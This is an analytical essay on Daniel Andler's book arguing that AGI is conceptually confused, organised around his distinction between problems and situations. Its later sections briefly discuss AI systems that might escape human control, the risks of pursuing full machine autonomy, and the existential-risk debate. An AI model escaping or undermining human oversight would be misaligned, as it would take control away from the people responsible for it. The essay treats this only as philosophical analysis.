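# Daniel Andler's "Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine : la double énigme" and his case against artificial general intelligence

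## The author, the book and the two enigmas

*Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine : la double énigme* ("Artificial intelligence, human intelligence: the double enigma") is a book by the French philosopher and former mathematician Daniel Andler. Gallimard published it in Paris on 4 May 2023. Andler asks whether artificial intelligence (AI) can become the equal of human intelligence, and answers that it cannot. He thinks the goal itself is confused, because intelligence in the human sense is not something an engineer could build into a device, however complex. His answer has little to do with a shortage of data or computing power. The book is therefore a case against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of tasks that human intelligence can do. Andler still expects very powerful AI systems, and worries about what people will hand over to them.

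### From logic to AI

Andler, born in 1946, began in model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. His *Academic CV* (2025) lists him as teaching mathematics at Orsay, near Paris, at 21. He earned a PhD at Berkeley in 1973 and a French state doctorate in 1975, and taught mathematics until 1989. He then held chairs of philosophy at Lille, at Nanterre and, from 1999 to 2015, at the Sorbonne. During these years he founded the Department of Cognitive Studies at the École normale supérieure, now a leading French centre for the sciences of the mind. In 2016 the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, the French academy for philosophy and the social sciences, elected him a member.

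Andler came to AI through one of its critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In an interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, he recalls arriving in Berkeley to write his mathematics thesis and, in 1970, joining a seminar where Dreyfus was developing an attack on the AI research of the day. John Searle, John Haugeland and Charles Taylor also attended at some point. Andler says he learned there that showing a machine cannot think is much harder than he had supposed, and that common-sense intuitions are not enough. The seminar led to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which Andler later helped to bring into French.

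He also saw the rival tradition develop up close. In the mid-1980s he worked at CREA, a Paris research centre, where a doctoral student in the next office, Yann Le Cun, was studying artificial neural networks. Le Cun met Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of these networks, at a round table that Andler organised in 1985. By then Andler was more interested in what the networks might reveal about the mind, and he returned to AI only in the late 2010s.

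The main idea of the book long predates the present AI boom. Andler published a chapter in 1987 asking whether "problem" is a universal key, and an article in 1993 called "Is context a problem?". In *La Silhouette de l'humain* (2016), which he regards as his main achievement, he argued that science can explain many mental capacities but seems unable to capture one, the capacity to behave appropriately in most real-life circumstances. He held that "appropriate" is an evaluative word and resists explanation in the terms of natural science. His 2023 account of intelligence grows out of that claim.

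### How the book came together

*Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* has 432 pages in two parts of five chapters each. In the first part, Andler tells the history of AI, from its sources in logic, computing and cybernetics to the systems of 2023. In the second, he asks what intelligence is, starting with whether comparing human and artificial intelligence makes sense. He then discusses animal and human intelligence, the "dreamed" AI of the AGI project, and finally ethics. The book has appeared in Italian, and Andler's CV also lists Arabic and Mandarin translations and a revised and enlarged French paperback due in September 2026.

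"AI" can mean a discipline, the property that the discipline tries to create, or a particular program, so Andler uses a different term for each. Ait Kaikai (2025), reviewing *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, points out that Andler keeps the abbreviation IA for the discipline and its institutions, writes *intelligence artificielle* in full for what they aim to create, and calls the products "artificial intelligent systems". The distinction matters to his argument because he can admire the discipline and its products while denying that its official aim makes sense.

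Andler signed the introduction on 1 August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. But chapter 5 has some 25 pages on the technology behind ChatGPT and on the strengths and weaknesses of generative AI, which composes new text or images on request. In *Intervista a Daniel Andler*, Bacaro asked him how he had reacted to ChatGPT while still writing. Andler said he had read the technical papers and had begun to feel like a philosopher who writes about quantum physics without grasping the mathematics, "a state I strongly dislike". He had always thought of AI as reactive, and a program that generates entirely new texts did not quite fit that view. He decided he could not dismiss it as "the same old story".

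The conclusions in the printed introduction are still dated 2022. ChatGPT led Andler to change his account of the technology but not his thesis about intelligence. Because that thesis is about what a concept means, no product launch can refute it. This counts in its favor if his analysis of the concept is right, but is otherwise a reason for suspicion.

### Mystery, enigma, problem

Andler's introduction begins with a story about a pregnant dolphin who signals to the woman studying her that the woman is pregnant too. The woman did not know this, and Andler asks the reader to grant that it happened. He uses the story to distinguish mysteries, problems and enigmas. A mystery is so far beyond our understanding that we cannot imagine closing the gap, while a problem is a task within our reach. An enigma lies between them, because it stuns us but we also feel challenged to solve it. Solving an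 enigma requires explaining both the puzzling event and why it stunned us. In the dolphin's case, the first explanation would be a causal chain running from echolocation to communication between the two animals. The second is that our ideas of what an animal can detect, understand and convey made the episode look impossible.

"Problem" has its everyday sense here. Later in the book, Andler uses it to mean a definite question put to an agent, with an answer that can in principle be checked, and contrasts it with a "situation", which is what a particular living being faces at a given moment.

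The first enigma is that AI advances all the time but never seems to come any closer to its target, an artificial intelligence equal to the human kind. Andler argues that this target is a chimera. Human intelligence, in his view, is not a definite function like a biological or mechanical one, so there is nothing definite to install. Each advance teaches researchers that intelligence was not where they had expected to find it, which he calls the "curse of AI". Boisseau (2024), in *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, describes how chess, conversation and musical composition each seemed to require intelligence until a machine managed it, after which people no longer thought so.

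Andler's second explanation is that the target looks reachable because of an illusion, the belief that intelligence is simply a set of capacities and that AI will have it once engineers have reproduced every one. The belief is tempting because a person acts intelligently in any given situation by using certain capacities, and each of these, taken alone, seems to lie within AI's reach.

The enigma depends largely on the observation that the target does not get closer. Someone who thinks that language models have brought it closer has no enigma to solve. A less charitable reading of the curse is that people change the criteria for intelligence whenever a machine meets them. To answer this objection, Andler needs an independent account of intelligence that shows the earlier criteria were wrong from the start.

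He offers one in answer to the second enigma, which is human intelligence. People talk about intelligence constantly, recognise it in one another and even measure it, with tests that have survived a great deal of criticism, yet they cannot say clearly what it is. Andler does not think that cognitive science is about to explain it, although the field is explaining depth perception and our systematic errors of reasoning.

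Andler answers that intelligence is a norm we apply to behaviour. To call someone intelligent is to judge how well that person's conduct fits his or her world. Ait Kaikai reports that Andler's examples of normative notions include courage. We can argue sensibly about whether an act was courageous, but nobody expects to find courage by taking the brain apart. Andler says that intelligence cannot be measured like a piece of string, but that it is not purely subjective either. In his English summary he compares it to ethical and aesthetic judgments, which people can reason about and often, though not always, agree on. The puzzlement again arises because intelligence always shows itself through particular mental faculties. We identify it with them, then inspect them one by one and find no trace of it.

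Both enigmas involve the same mistake of treating intelligence as a stock of specialised faculties. But the answer to the second does not by itself rule out intelligent machines. A norm for behaviour could apply to anything that behaves, so one might judge how well a robot's conduct fits its surroundings. To conclude that only a human being can have intelligence in the human sense, Andler also needs the premise that machines solve problems and never find themselves in situations.

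### A history of retreats

After the book came out, people asked Andler how he had written 400 pages so quickly about something they thought was only a year or so old. He tells the history of AI partly to correct that impression, but also to support his argument, because he presents it as a series of retreats from what the founders wanted.

The founders of artificial intelligence, who named the field at a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, wanted a computer system with intelligence in the full sense. In the chapter *IA, quo vadis ?* (2026), Andler and the roboticist and cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi distinguish two ways of understanding this aim. Synthetic intelligence is of the same nature as ours and differs only in how it is produced, as a synthetic chemical is the same substance as the natural one. Substitute intelligence is an *ersatz* that does the work in many cases without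 being the same thing. Synthetic intelligence is far more demanding, since it allows no gap between the operations of the human mind and those of the machine.

Chapter 1 of *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* lists five renunciations: of "thinking" thought, of equivalence with human intelligence, of general intelligence, of independence from human intelligence, and of reflection.

When researchers gave up "thinking" thought, they set aside the inner life, including consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's actions. In this they followed Alan Turing, who had already replaced the traditional notion of thought, tied to a conscious "I", with the ability to produce a coherent flow of statements, which one can test in conversation. Andler and Khamassi argue that researchers also had to give up equivalence with human intelligence and settle for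 the *ersatz*, because it is very hard to conceive of human cognition without these things.

The loss of generality mattered most in practice. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of AI's founders, had designed a "General Problem Solver" meant to handle a wide variety of problems, as people do. Their successors settled for one program per task.

These programs belonged to symbolic AI, which treats thinking as a kind of logic: the computer applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for things and ideas. Andler told Forestier that programmers first worked in "micro-worlds", drastically simplified versions of a domain, but their solutions did not carry over to the real one. They then interviewed human experts and wrote down the rules these people followed, producing "expert systems". These systems clearly depended on human intelligence, since the machine had only the competence that experts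 could spell out for it.

From the 1980s, a growing group of researchers stopped using consciously followed rules as their model and turned to neural networks, an approach then called connectionism and later deep learning. A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. It learns from many examples by adjusting the connections between units until it picks out the patterns that matter. In 2012, such a network beat its rivals by a wide margin in an image-recognition contest, and the approach soon dominated the field.

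Andler and Khamassi call the retreats fruitful because they let researchers take on problems that turned out to be solvable. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold, which won some of its creators a Nobel Prize. Some researchers regarded the retreats as tactical or provisional, others as permanent.

The history somewhat weakens the first enigma, however. If AI advanced for decades without getting closer to its original goal, the goal may be a chimera, or hardly anyone may have been pursuing it. Researchers who write one program per task will make progress on those tasks whether or not general intelligence is possible. The history does not show which explanation is right, so Andler's case depends on his analysis of intelligence.

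A few researchers revived the aim of artificial general intelligence at the end of the 1990s, but for years most of their colleagues regarded it as a utopia or a marketing exercise. Deep learning made it respectable again in the 2010s. Large language models followed. These networks learn from enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, and human trainers then steer them towards better answers. ChatGPT, built on such a model, could answer questions on almost any subject and move from one kind of task to another. Andler and Khamassi compare its effect on the sceptics to a knockout punch from a boxer who was already ahead. They grant that these systems suggest the beginnings of real intelligence, but stress that nobody can fully explain how the systems work.

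Andler wonders in chapter 5 whether AI is entering a third epoch, after the symbolic and the connectionist. He gave Bacaro two reasons for thinking it is. The architecture of language models seems to imitate symbolic operations inside a neural network, and some of the deepest thinkers in the field say that full intelligence will require new ideas.

In a talk at the World Policy Conference in November 2023, Andler (2023) explained why the old ambition could return so easily. From the start, the field had two projects, to build a computer that thinks as humans do and to automate the solution of as many kinds of problem as possible. The founders could treat them as one because they believed that thinking is nothing more than the ability to solve problems. If so, every automated task brings the thinking machine closer, and a program that handles almost any task must nearly be one.

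However, the language models revived only generality, not the inner life that researchers had set aside at the start. Andler and Khamassi observe that while AGI looked like a distant dream, it had not seemed urgent to ask which other properties of human intelligence it would need to be a coherent goal: autonomy, consciousness, perhaps morality. Those questions received serious attention only once AGI appeared to be within reach.

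## Why Andler says AI solves problems but cannot handle situations

Andler makes his main argument in chapters 6 to 8, about a hundred pages that Tremblay (2023), reviewing *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, thought any summary would betray. In outline it has five steps:

1. AI research and much of psychology treat intelligence as the ability to solve problems.
2. Machines seem to lack certain ingredients, such as consciousness and common sense. Adding these one by one does not turn a problem solver into an intelligence of the human kind.
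3. Animal intelligence, including ours, consists in dealing with situations.
4. Turning a situation into a problem is itself the work of intelligence.
5. A system that starts from problems therefore starts after someone has done that work, and so it lacks intelligence in the human sense.

### The search for a missing ingredient

Andler calls the view in step 1 *panproblémisme*. Boisseau explains that Andler finds it both in researchers who try to reproduce human mental processes and in those who look for other routes to the same results. Andler told Forestier that he has to fight both AI optimists and psychologists who persist in seeing human intelligence as problem solving.

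In chapter 6, Andler discusses three ways of avoiding a comparison between human and artificial intelligence, then accepts the comparison. He says that AI fails at many types of problem that people can solve, and solves others that people cannot, because they can't process enough data quickly enough. One can then look for some resource that AI lacks, which Andler tries first, or ask whether intelligence is something other than problem solving.

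Ait Kaikai lists Andler's five candidates. A conscious system would be closer to human intelligence, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to say what engineers should add. Present systems also attach no meaning to what they do, which can have grave results in a car or an aircraft. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, helps people learn and improve. A chatbot can recognise and express emotions, but Andler finds it hard to see how a system with no body, and so no self, could feel them.

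The remaining candidate is common sense, a term that Andler told Forestier covers two things. One is a stock of facts that people acquire through experience, mostly in early childhood. As an example of what goes wrong without it, Andler and Khamassi cite ChatGPT's answer that thirty shirts would take thirty hours to dry in the sun if five shirts take five. Andler sees no conceptual obstacle to collecting such facts. The other part of common sense is an aptitude for approaching a situation in a way that usually lets one cope with it, a kind of "sense" of situations, which he thinks is out of AI's reach.

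At the end of the search, Andler concludes that human intelligence has two large compartments, one for problems in the strict sense and one for mental tasks that may have nothing in common except that they are not problems. Ait Kaikai finds this inconclusive, and she is right, because the failure of five candidates does not rule out a sixth.

He gives a better reason in an interview, Renaissance Numérique's *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024). He says that consciousness, emotion, understanding and autonomy all come into play when a human being lives through a situation. If so, they are aspects of a single condition, and an engineer could not add them to a problem solver as separate modules. But this reason makes step 2 depend on step 3.

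### Problems and situations

| | Problem | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A precise question put to an agent, with a clear-cut answer in principle, even if nobody knows it yet | What happens to a particular living being at a given moment |
| Relevant features | The statement of the problem supplies them | The one who is in it has to pick them out |
| Stakes | The solver need not have any | They belong to the one who is in it |
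| Governing norm | Correctness: once someone has checked the answer, there is nothing left to discuss | Conduct is more or less satisfactory, and people can go on arguing about it |
| Example | Finding a winning strategy at checkers | Deciding whether to punish one's child |

Andler takes the distinction between problems and situations partly from Dreyfus and tries to make it more radical. Boisseau reports that, for Andler, a situation is always singular, concrete and lived. It belongs to the relation between an animal and its *Umwelt*, the biologists' word for the surroundings as they exist for that animal. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to adapt to new situations and take charge of them. Andler connects it with having a body that one can lose. He told Renaissance Numérique that we develop the intelligence to preserve ourselves because we fear death.

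Andler claims that intelligence is a norm and not a function, but in his interview with Bacaro he also calls it a faculty that evolution gave us for dealing with situations. The two descriptions are compatible if "dealing with" a situation means dealing with it well enough. Evolution can explain the mechanisms a person uses, but those mechanisms don't settle whether she coped well, which is a judgment about how well her conduct suited her world.

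Different kinds of norms apply to problems and situations. When a program answers a question, we can check the answer. If the program is symbolic, we can also check that it applied its rules correctly, though Andler notes that this second check is unavailable for systems that learn statistically. There is no strict criterion for handling a situation, and our judgments about it stay open to argument, as ethical judgments do.

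People often cope with a situation by turning it into a problem, which Andler calls problematising. His example is the interview he is giving, where he has to respond quickly to a complex question, with his own concerns in play. He can cope by setting himself the problem of finding a very short answer. Other situations can't be turned into a problem in any obvious way. World poverty, for example, depends on thousands of factors, and people disagree about what would count as a solution.

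### The elderly aunt

Andler mentions inviting an old aunt to a family party as one of the small choices that depend on a mass of considerations, memories and hopes. Suppose that a woman is planning her father's eightieth birthday. The aunt is his sister, and the two quarrelled over a house years ago. The woman remembers that her father went quiet at Christmas when somebody mentioned his sister, and she takes this as a sign that he misses her. The aunt's height and the colour of her front door never occur to the woman, so she doesn't have to rule them out as irrelevant. She does think of the quarrel, but she still has to decide whether it is a reason to leave the aunt out or the best reason to invite her, since there may not be many more birthdays.

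Before a traditional program could make the decision, the niece would have to list the relevant facts, weight each one and state a goal, such as the greatest enjoyment for twenty guests. The program could then find the best guest list. But by then she would have settled nearly everything that made the choice hard, including whether enjoyment is the purpose of the evening. Andler told Forestier that AI specialists ask for the relevant features and offer to model the rest, without noticing that human intelligence has already turned the situation into a problem.

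Nobody can check the niece's decision the way they would check a sum. If the aunt comes and cries through the speeches, the niece's brother may think the invitation was a mistake, while the niece may think their father needed to see his sister, and both can give reasons.

She might also telephone the aunt to sound her out, but that would change the situation by letting the aunt know there is a party. In *AI 與人類智慧* ("AI and human intelligence"), the Taiwanese sociologist 黃 (2026) highlights this ability to change situations by acting in them. He links it to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life, which treats action and situation as two aspects of the same thing.

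### Impossible, or only true of older systems?

Step 5 accurately describes the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose builders had to write down what mattered. It is much less accurate for networks that learn. In *Robots parleurs*, a May 2026 review of Thibaut Giraud's *La Parole aux machines* (2025), Anselin describes a language model that had learned chess only from written records of games, without being told that there was a board. Researchers found artificial neurons in the model whose activity varied with whether a piece stood on a given square. When they changed the values of these neurons, the model played on as if the piece were gone.

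A present-day chatbot given two rambling paragraphs about the aunt will usually pick out the quarrel and the father's age, and may ask what he would want. This makes Andler's 2024 claim that AI is "incapable of problematizing" hard to defend as a description of what these systems produce.

He could answer that people still do the work, only earlier. They played the chess games and wrote the many accounts of family quarrels in the training data, and engineers chose the training goal. But the niece also learned about families from the people who raised her, and evolution shaped what she notices, so this argument would disqualify her as well as the machine.

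To save step 5, Andler has to identify something the niece has and the program lacks even when both pick out the same facts. The obvious candidate is that the outcome matters to her, because it is her father's birthday and she will have to live with what happens, whereas the program has no family.

Andler's argument therefore contains two claims that he tends not to distinguish. The relevance claim is that a machine cannot work out for itself what matters in a situation. Experiments can refute this claim because it is about what machines can do. The stakes claim is that nothing matters *to* a machine, so it is never in a situation, whatever it can do. This second claim is the one that would support a conceptual impossibility, which is how Boisseau reads the book. It also makes sense of Andler's remark to Forestier that specialists make a category error when they hope to give a system a sense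 of the situation.

### The functionalist objection

Giraud, a functionalist, holds that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning its relations to other mental states and to behaviour, whatever it is made of. A computer with the same functional organisation as a brain could therefore, in principle, have comparable mental states. The objection also applies easily to the stakes claim. For a functionalist, caring about an outcome means being in a state that directs attention, ranks the options and influences later behaviour. If a machine had such states, it would have something at stake.

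Giraud also accuses defenders of human uniqueness of announcing that no machine will ever perform some task and then, when one does, appealing to a vague and ineffable difference between humans and machines. Anselin says Giraud's particular targets are the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven and the engineer Luc Julia, not Andler.

The charge fits Andler only in part. He was already questioning the reduction of thought to problem solving in 1987, so he did not invent the distinction in response to ChatGPT. He also says what the difference is, and Bacaro describes him as favouring a minimal naturalism. But Andler writes in the same introduction that intelligence is not a mystery, while genuine autonomy is. He also told Bacaro that he hopes to work out the concept of a situation in more detail than he did in the book. This is a large gap, because so much of his case rests on that concept.

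Andler's best reply to the functionalist would start from the idea of intelligence as a norm. Functionalism is a theory of mental states, while for Andler intelligence depends on how well an individual's conduct suits that individual's world. A machine's internal organisation might match ours without the machine having a world of its own for its conduct to suit. For example, a navigation program can find the way for a lost driver without ever being lost itself. Anselin raises a related difficulty for Giraud, who describes language models as simulators, not agents, yet credits them with some autonomy in their values.

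The reply works well against a program that only answers questions, but less well against a robot that has to keep itself running. Andler told Forestier that an AI's link to its robot will lack the affective, vital dimension of his own link to his body. A functionalist will ask what that dimension is, if not further causal roles, and Andler has not yet fully answered.

### The evidence from AI systems

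In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, Andler calls it an illusion that AI approaches human-level intelligence by solving more and more problems. At the World Policy Conference, he had traced this expectation to two assumptions, first that AI will eventually solve every kind of problem the human mind can solve, and second that it would then have reached human-level intelligence. He thought both were implausible, though the first less so. AI's success at hard problems is relevant only to the first assumption.

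As late as October 2025, Andler and Khamassi wrote that language models mimic reasoning but cannot really reason, and that they cannot do tasks too far from their training examples. In the same chapter, they grant that newer models, which break a problem into steps and check their answers, can solve very difficult problems, notably in mathematics. Some researchers object that the reasoning such a model writes out is not how it reaches its answer.

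Andler's argument depends little on who is right about that. The mathematical questions are problems in his strictest sense, with answers that can be checked, and people posed them. A program that solved all of them, however it did so, would still fit his description of AI as a problem solver.

Work in evolutionary robotics, where researchers select and vary the best robots over many generations, bears more directly on the relevance claim. Andler and Khamassi illustrate its findings with a large maze. The programmer knows that the exit lies to the north, but the only route first runs a long way south. If the programmer scores the robots by how close they get to the exit, those that head south score badly and are eliminated. A bonus for trying new routes keeps them in the selection until one gets out. Andler could point out that a human chose both the goal and the bonus, but nobody told the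 robots that going south mattered, and the programmer's own idea of what was relevant had kept them from finding the exit.

Andler and Khamassi also distinguish solving problems from coping with new situations, and both from identifying new problems. They suggest that one might build a benchmark for posing new and worthwhile questions, though they admit that how to do so is far from obvious. They write that human intelligence lies partly in deciding what one needs to know.

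The division of labour in mathematics has begun to shift in this direction. In the most common arrangement described in 2025, a mathematician defines a space of objects and an AI system searches it for connections. In a more advanced arrangement, the system also helps to define the space. Researchers sometimes hand over a complete cycle of work too, but they still define the problem and supervise the stages. Deciding where to search is part of turning an unclear situation into a definite question, so a system that helps with that decision already does some of the work reserved for human intelligence in step 4.

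These cases and the chess network make the relevance claim hard to maintain for AI in general, but a narrower doubt remains. Andler and Khamassi observe that we expect a person who succeeds at very hard tasks to manage easy ones, and that AI systems have regularly violated this expectation. A system's skill at mazes or mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of its skill at dealing with an aunt, where no score exists to show whether it has done well.

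### Could anything count against the stakes claim?

The stakes claim is not about performance, so no test result could refute it, and it cannot support any prediction about what AI will fail to do. Andler still makes such predictions. He told Renaissance Numérique that AI will not replace airline captains or chief executives, partly for the separate reason that no substitute is ever perfect. But if a program could notice what a good chief executive notices and make equally good decisions, those decisions would not show that it had nothing at stake.

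Conceptual claims can still face counterexamples. Suppose the niece asks a colleague who has never met the family, and he gives her excellent advice. The quarrel doesn't matter to him, but most people would call the advice intelligent. Andler can say that the colleague is in a situation too, because a friend has asked for his help, and that he draws on his own life. But then a person can be intelligent about a situation without being in it, as long as they are in some situation of their own. Andler would then have to explain why equally good advice from a program is not also intelligent.

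A machine that had to maintain itself and could perish would be a harder case for Andler's argument. He told Forestier that some results seem to show that silicon-based life is impossible, but he also told Bacaro that he expects artificial life and AI to come together within thirty years. If such a machine had surroundings that mattered to it, it would seem to have situations by his own account of animal intelligence, and his claim that machines cannot handle situations would hold only for the kinds built so far. He could still deny that it had intelligence in the human sense, which he thinks only human beings can have, but that standard also excludes the dolphin in his introduction.

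## What he concludes about AGI, superintelligence and risk

People who disagree about whether AGI is possible often have different things in mind. In *IA, quo vadis ?*, which they wrote in October 2025 for a volume that the publisher Odile Jacob announced for autumn 2026, Andler and Khamassi distinguish three definitions, each more demanding than the last:

- Checkable-task AGI can do any information task that people can do, provided that someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and can score the answer.
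- Human-level AGI can do everything that human intelligence can do.
- Humanlike AGI has an intelligence of the same nature as ours, which is what Andler calls synthetic intelligence.

They admit that none of these is entirely clear, because each refers to human abilities and there is no agreed account of human intelligence.

The checkable-task definition comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers who announced in a 2023 article that AGI was already here. They think generality comes in degrees, so present models have some of it and later ones will have more without needing a breakthrough. Andler and Khamassi grant that the models seem competent at a huge range of checkable tasks, but object that the exceptions, tasks too far from the training examples, are not rare. Andler has no objection in principle here, since the tasks are all problems in his sense.

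He rejects the other two definitions, though he doesn't always keep them apart. In the abstract of his talk on AGI of 17 October 2025 (Collège de France, 2025), Andler takes AGI to mean "human-like or human-level intelligence" and defines both as a system that could stand in for a person in any cognitive process. But a machine might do everything a person can do without being at all like a person. His argument about problems and situations applies mainly to humanlike AGI, so he needs another argument against human-level AGI.

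### No perfect substitute

Andler told Renaissance Numérique that no substitute can replace the original in every case, whether it is an autopilot, a machine tool or an AI system. He calls this "an empirical lesson" and doubts that anyone could find a counterexample. A substitute may do very well, probably better than a person, and then fail badly in a case its designers did not foresee. This is why he does not expect AI to replace airline captains, even though aircraft can land automatically. Andler and Khamassi take a similar view of radiology, where they say AI gives professionals valuable tools but does not replace them.

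The lesson may well be true, but it does not show that captains will keep their jobs. People don't meet the standard of "in every case" either, since one captain is not a perfect substitute for another, yet airlines swap them every day. Imperfect substitutes also often displace originals, as cars replaced horses on the roads without being able to do everything a horse can. An airline would only have to ask whether the machine did well enough and whether its failures were worse than those of human pilots.

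Andler blames the collapse on contingencies that nobody allowed for when setting up the substitute. This explanation fits a device built for a fixed list of cases better than it fits a system that can learn from new ones, so it is unclear how far the lesson carries over.

### Superintelligence and overpowered AI

Chapter 9 of *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* is about AI far more intelligent than any human. In the passage that Ait Kaikai quotes, Andler imagines two forms of it. One resembles human intelligence but is much more powerful, like the mind of a super-genius. The other is not humanlike and reaches superhuman performance without going through a human stage.

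Andler told Renaissance Numérique that belief in superintelligence comes from science fiction, and that a century of repetition has made the idea seem plausible. That may explain why people believe in it, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. His account of intelligence gives a better reason for doubt. If intelligence is a norm for judging conduct, it is not a quantity that a machine could have a thousand times more of. This counts against the super-genius but not against the other form of superintelligence, because that machine would be superior in what it could do.

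The title of the chapter's last section refers to a "double limit" that superintelligence, and therefore AI, will probably never cross. The closing pages compare AI's scientific abilities with human ingenuity, which Andler thinks is superior. But he concedes that, against all likelihood, this ingenuity might produce a revolutionary idea for a profoundly different kind of AI, with mechanisms unrelated to human thinking. He therefore regards a non-humanlike superintelligence as very improbable, which is a much weaker claim than calling it incoherent. His estimate also depends on how much AI can contribute to science, and by 2025 he and Khamassi had little doubt that it would give decisive help to most of the natural sciences.

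In the 2025 chapter, Andler and Khamassi turn from improbable superintelligence to a kind of AI that they expect, or at least think we should prepare for. They call an AI system "overpowered" (*surpuissante*) if it goes far beyond those of 2025. AGI on any of the three definitions would qualify, as would superintelligence. But they are most interested in a system that neither equals nor surpasses human intelligence as a whole, and gets its power from speed and access to information on a scale we can't match. Such a system could arise within years or decades if present trends simply continued. They call it a strange intelligence, and suggest that language models may already be an example.

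They also say we would recognise it because it would give us correct answers, perhaps without our asking, that we could not have found ourselves. We would be unable to imagine how it had found them, and would be as astonished as we are by octopuses and migrating birds. They say such a system would escape our control because we would not understand how it worked.

This does not seem much less alarming than superintelligence. A machine that outperforms people at finding weaknesses in computer networks can do damage whether or not "intelligent" is the right word for it. Andler and Khamassi nevertheless think fears that AI will subjugate or exterminate humanity are exaggerated. Their main reason concerns autonomy.

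### "Incoherent, dangerous and useless"

In the book's introduction, Andler says AI research aims both to bring systems ever closer to human intelligence and to give them as much autonomy as possible, up to total autonomy. He calls this double aim incoherent, dangerous and useless.

Andler argues that the concept of a robot with genuine, human autonomy is unintelligible because such autonomy is a mystery. If human autonomy is beyond our understanding, nobody could write a specification for an autonomous machine, but that does not show that such a machine is impossible. Evolution produced human autonomy without a specification, and engineers have trained networks with abilities they can't explain.

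Andler calls the aim dangerous because it can only lead to systems that are difficult to understand and, by definition, even more difficult to control. If the danger comes from the systems engineers actually build in pursuing that aim, rather than from a machine that cannot exist, this is consistent with his claim that the aim is incoherent. But then he has accepted that a system without genuine autonomy can be dangerously hard to control.

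Finally, Andler argues that the aim is useless because we need docile, powerful and versatile tools, not "pseudo-persons" with an inhuman form of cognition. He wants engineers to build teams of people and machines whose design keeps people in the main role. Otherwise, he expects people to give up that role because of habit, laziness and the demand for productivity. This is the most practical of his three charges, but it assumes that a docile tool can do the work, which researchers in Khamassi's field have reasons to doubt.

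### Why roboticists want autonomy

The maze from the previous section shows why, since the robots escaped only when they received a bonus for trying new routes. A machine can solve a problem whose solution nobody knows only if it has some freedom to choose where to look.

Andler and Khamassi distinguish derived autonomy from original autonomy. A robot has derived autonomy when it chooses the means to a goal that somebody else has set. For example, a robot whose final goal is to become unbeatable at chess may choose sub-goals such as recharging its battery or practising how to grip the pieces, but it is not free to give up playing and watch others instead. Original autonomy would include setting its own ultimate goals. Philosophers have tried for years, without success, to stop roboticists from calling the derived kind "autonomy".

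Andler and Khamassi also argue in the chapter that AI needs bodies. Their example is a chatbot asked whether a man 1.90 metres tall and weighing 120 kilos can carry a solid wood table for eight, alone, with a ten-litre pot of water on top. The answer depends on balance as well as strength, because a long object held by the middle is hard to keep level, which people know from handling things. They infer that AI will not come near AGI until it incorporates some lessons from robots that explore the world for themselves.

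According to the chapter, autonomous robotics is likely to bring AI closer to AGI, but "one of us", evidently Andler, finds it implausible that AI will ever get there. He had told Forestier that research like Khamassi's, on AI embodied from the start, would produce interesting projects, but that he was sceptical about pushing the analogy with living bodies all the way.

Andler's views on autonomy are also in some tension with the book. In 2022 he called the pursuit of maximal autonomy useless, but in 2025 he signed a chapter that presents autonomy as a key ingredient of intelligence. He can hold both views if he wants machines to have only as much derived autonomy as a task requires. But then tools and pseudo-persons differ only in degree, whereas the introduction seemed to draw a clear line between them.

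### The dangers he takes seriously

At the World Policy Conference in December 2024, Andler (2024) sorted the achievements and promises of AI by whether they were realistic and whether they were good for us:

| | Beneficial at first sight | Dangerous or toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Smart search engines; scientific, medical, legal and driving assistance | Near-perfect chatbots, especially AI companions; AI poets, novelists and composers |
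| Unsupported by present achievements | AGI that can explain itself; safe cars that need no driver anywhere | "Black box" AGI; fully autonomous AI doctors, teachers, judges, police officers and chief executives |

Andler considers black-box AGI dangerous "but mercifully, unsupported", so he spends more time on what already exists. He is harshest about artificial systems that pass for people. He thinks governments should have banned them from the start because they destroy trust. With Renaissance Numérique, he endorsed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that the people who make such systems, like counterfeiters, belong in prison.

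Andler and Khamassi add that AI does not need to be general, overpowered or highly autonomous to do harm, since military robots with very limited abilities have injured and even killed people by mistake. They also object to the power of the few people who control the industry, and list ways large technology companies have loosened their own rules. Several closed their AI ethics teams, and Google dropped its internal ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance. Andler and Khamassi end by asking whether the real existential threat might be a handful of overpowered individuals.

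His most original worry is about machines that make policy. He asked Forestier to imagine a system that takes in a very complex social question, such as the drinking water supply of an African country, and produces a complete policy. If people judged enough of its policies to be good, rightly or wrongly, they might hand over whole areas of national life, perhaps even nuclear deterrence. Such blind trust would make political debate impossible. The system would also have learned from past human strategies, some of which may have worked only by luck.

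This danger follows from his theory of intelligence. A country's water supply is a situation, and people disagree about what would count as a good outcome. A machine that treats it as a problem with a best answer settles those disagreements without debate, and could do so even if all its calculations were correct.

In chapter 10 of the book, Andler contrasts "futurists", who focus on hypothetical long-term dangers, with "presentists", who focus on the harms AI is doing now. He is closer to the presentists, although his fears about policy machines and overpowered AI also concern the future. In his 2023 conference talk, he called the worry about existential risk "misplaced".

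He also suspects that the industry benefits from alarm. He remarked to Forestier that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses his warnings to present himself as something like the most important person in history. Andler and Khamassi, drawing on the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, suggest that AI executives also want governments to treat them as indispensable experts when they discuss regulation. All this may be true, and it is a reason to check what executives say, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. It also doesn't easily apply to the physicist Stephen Hawking or the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom the chapter names among those who took the danger seriously.

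### Does catastrophe require original autonomy?

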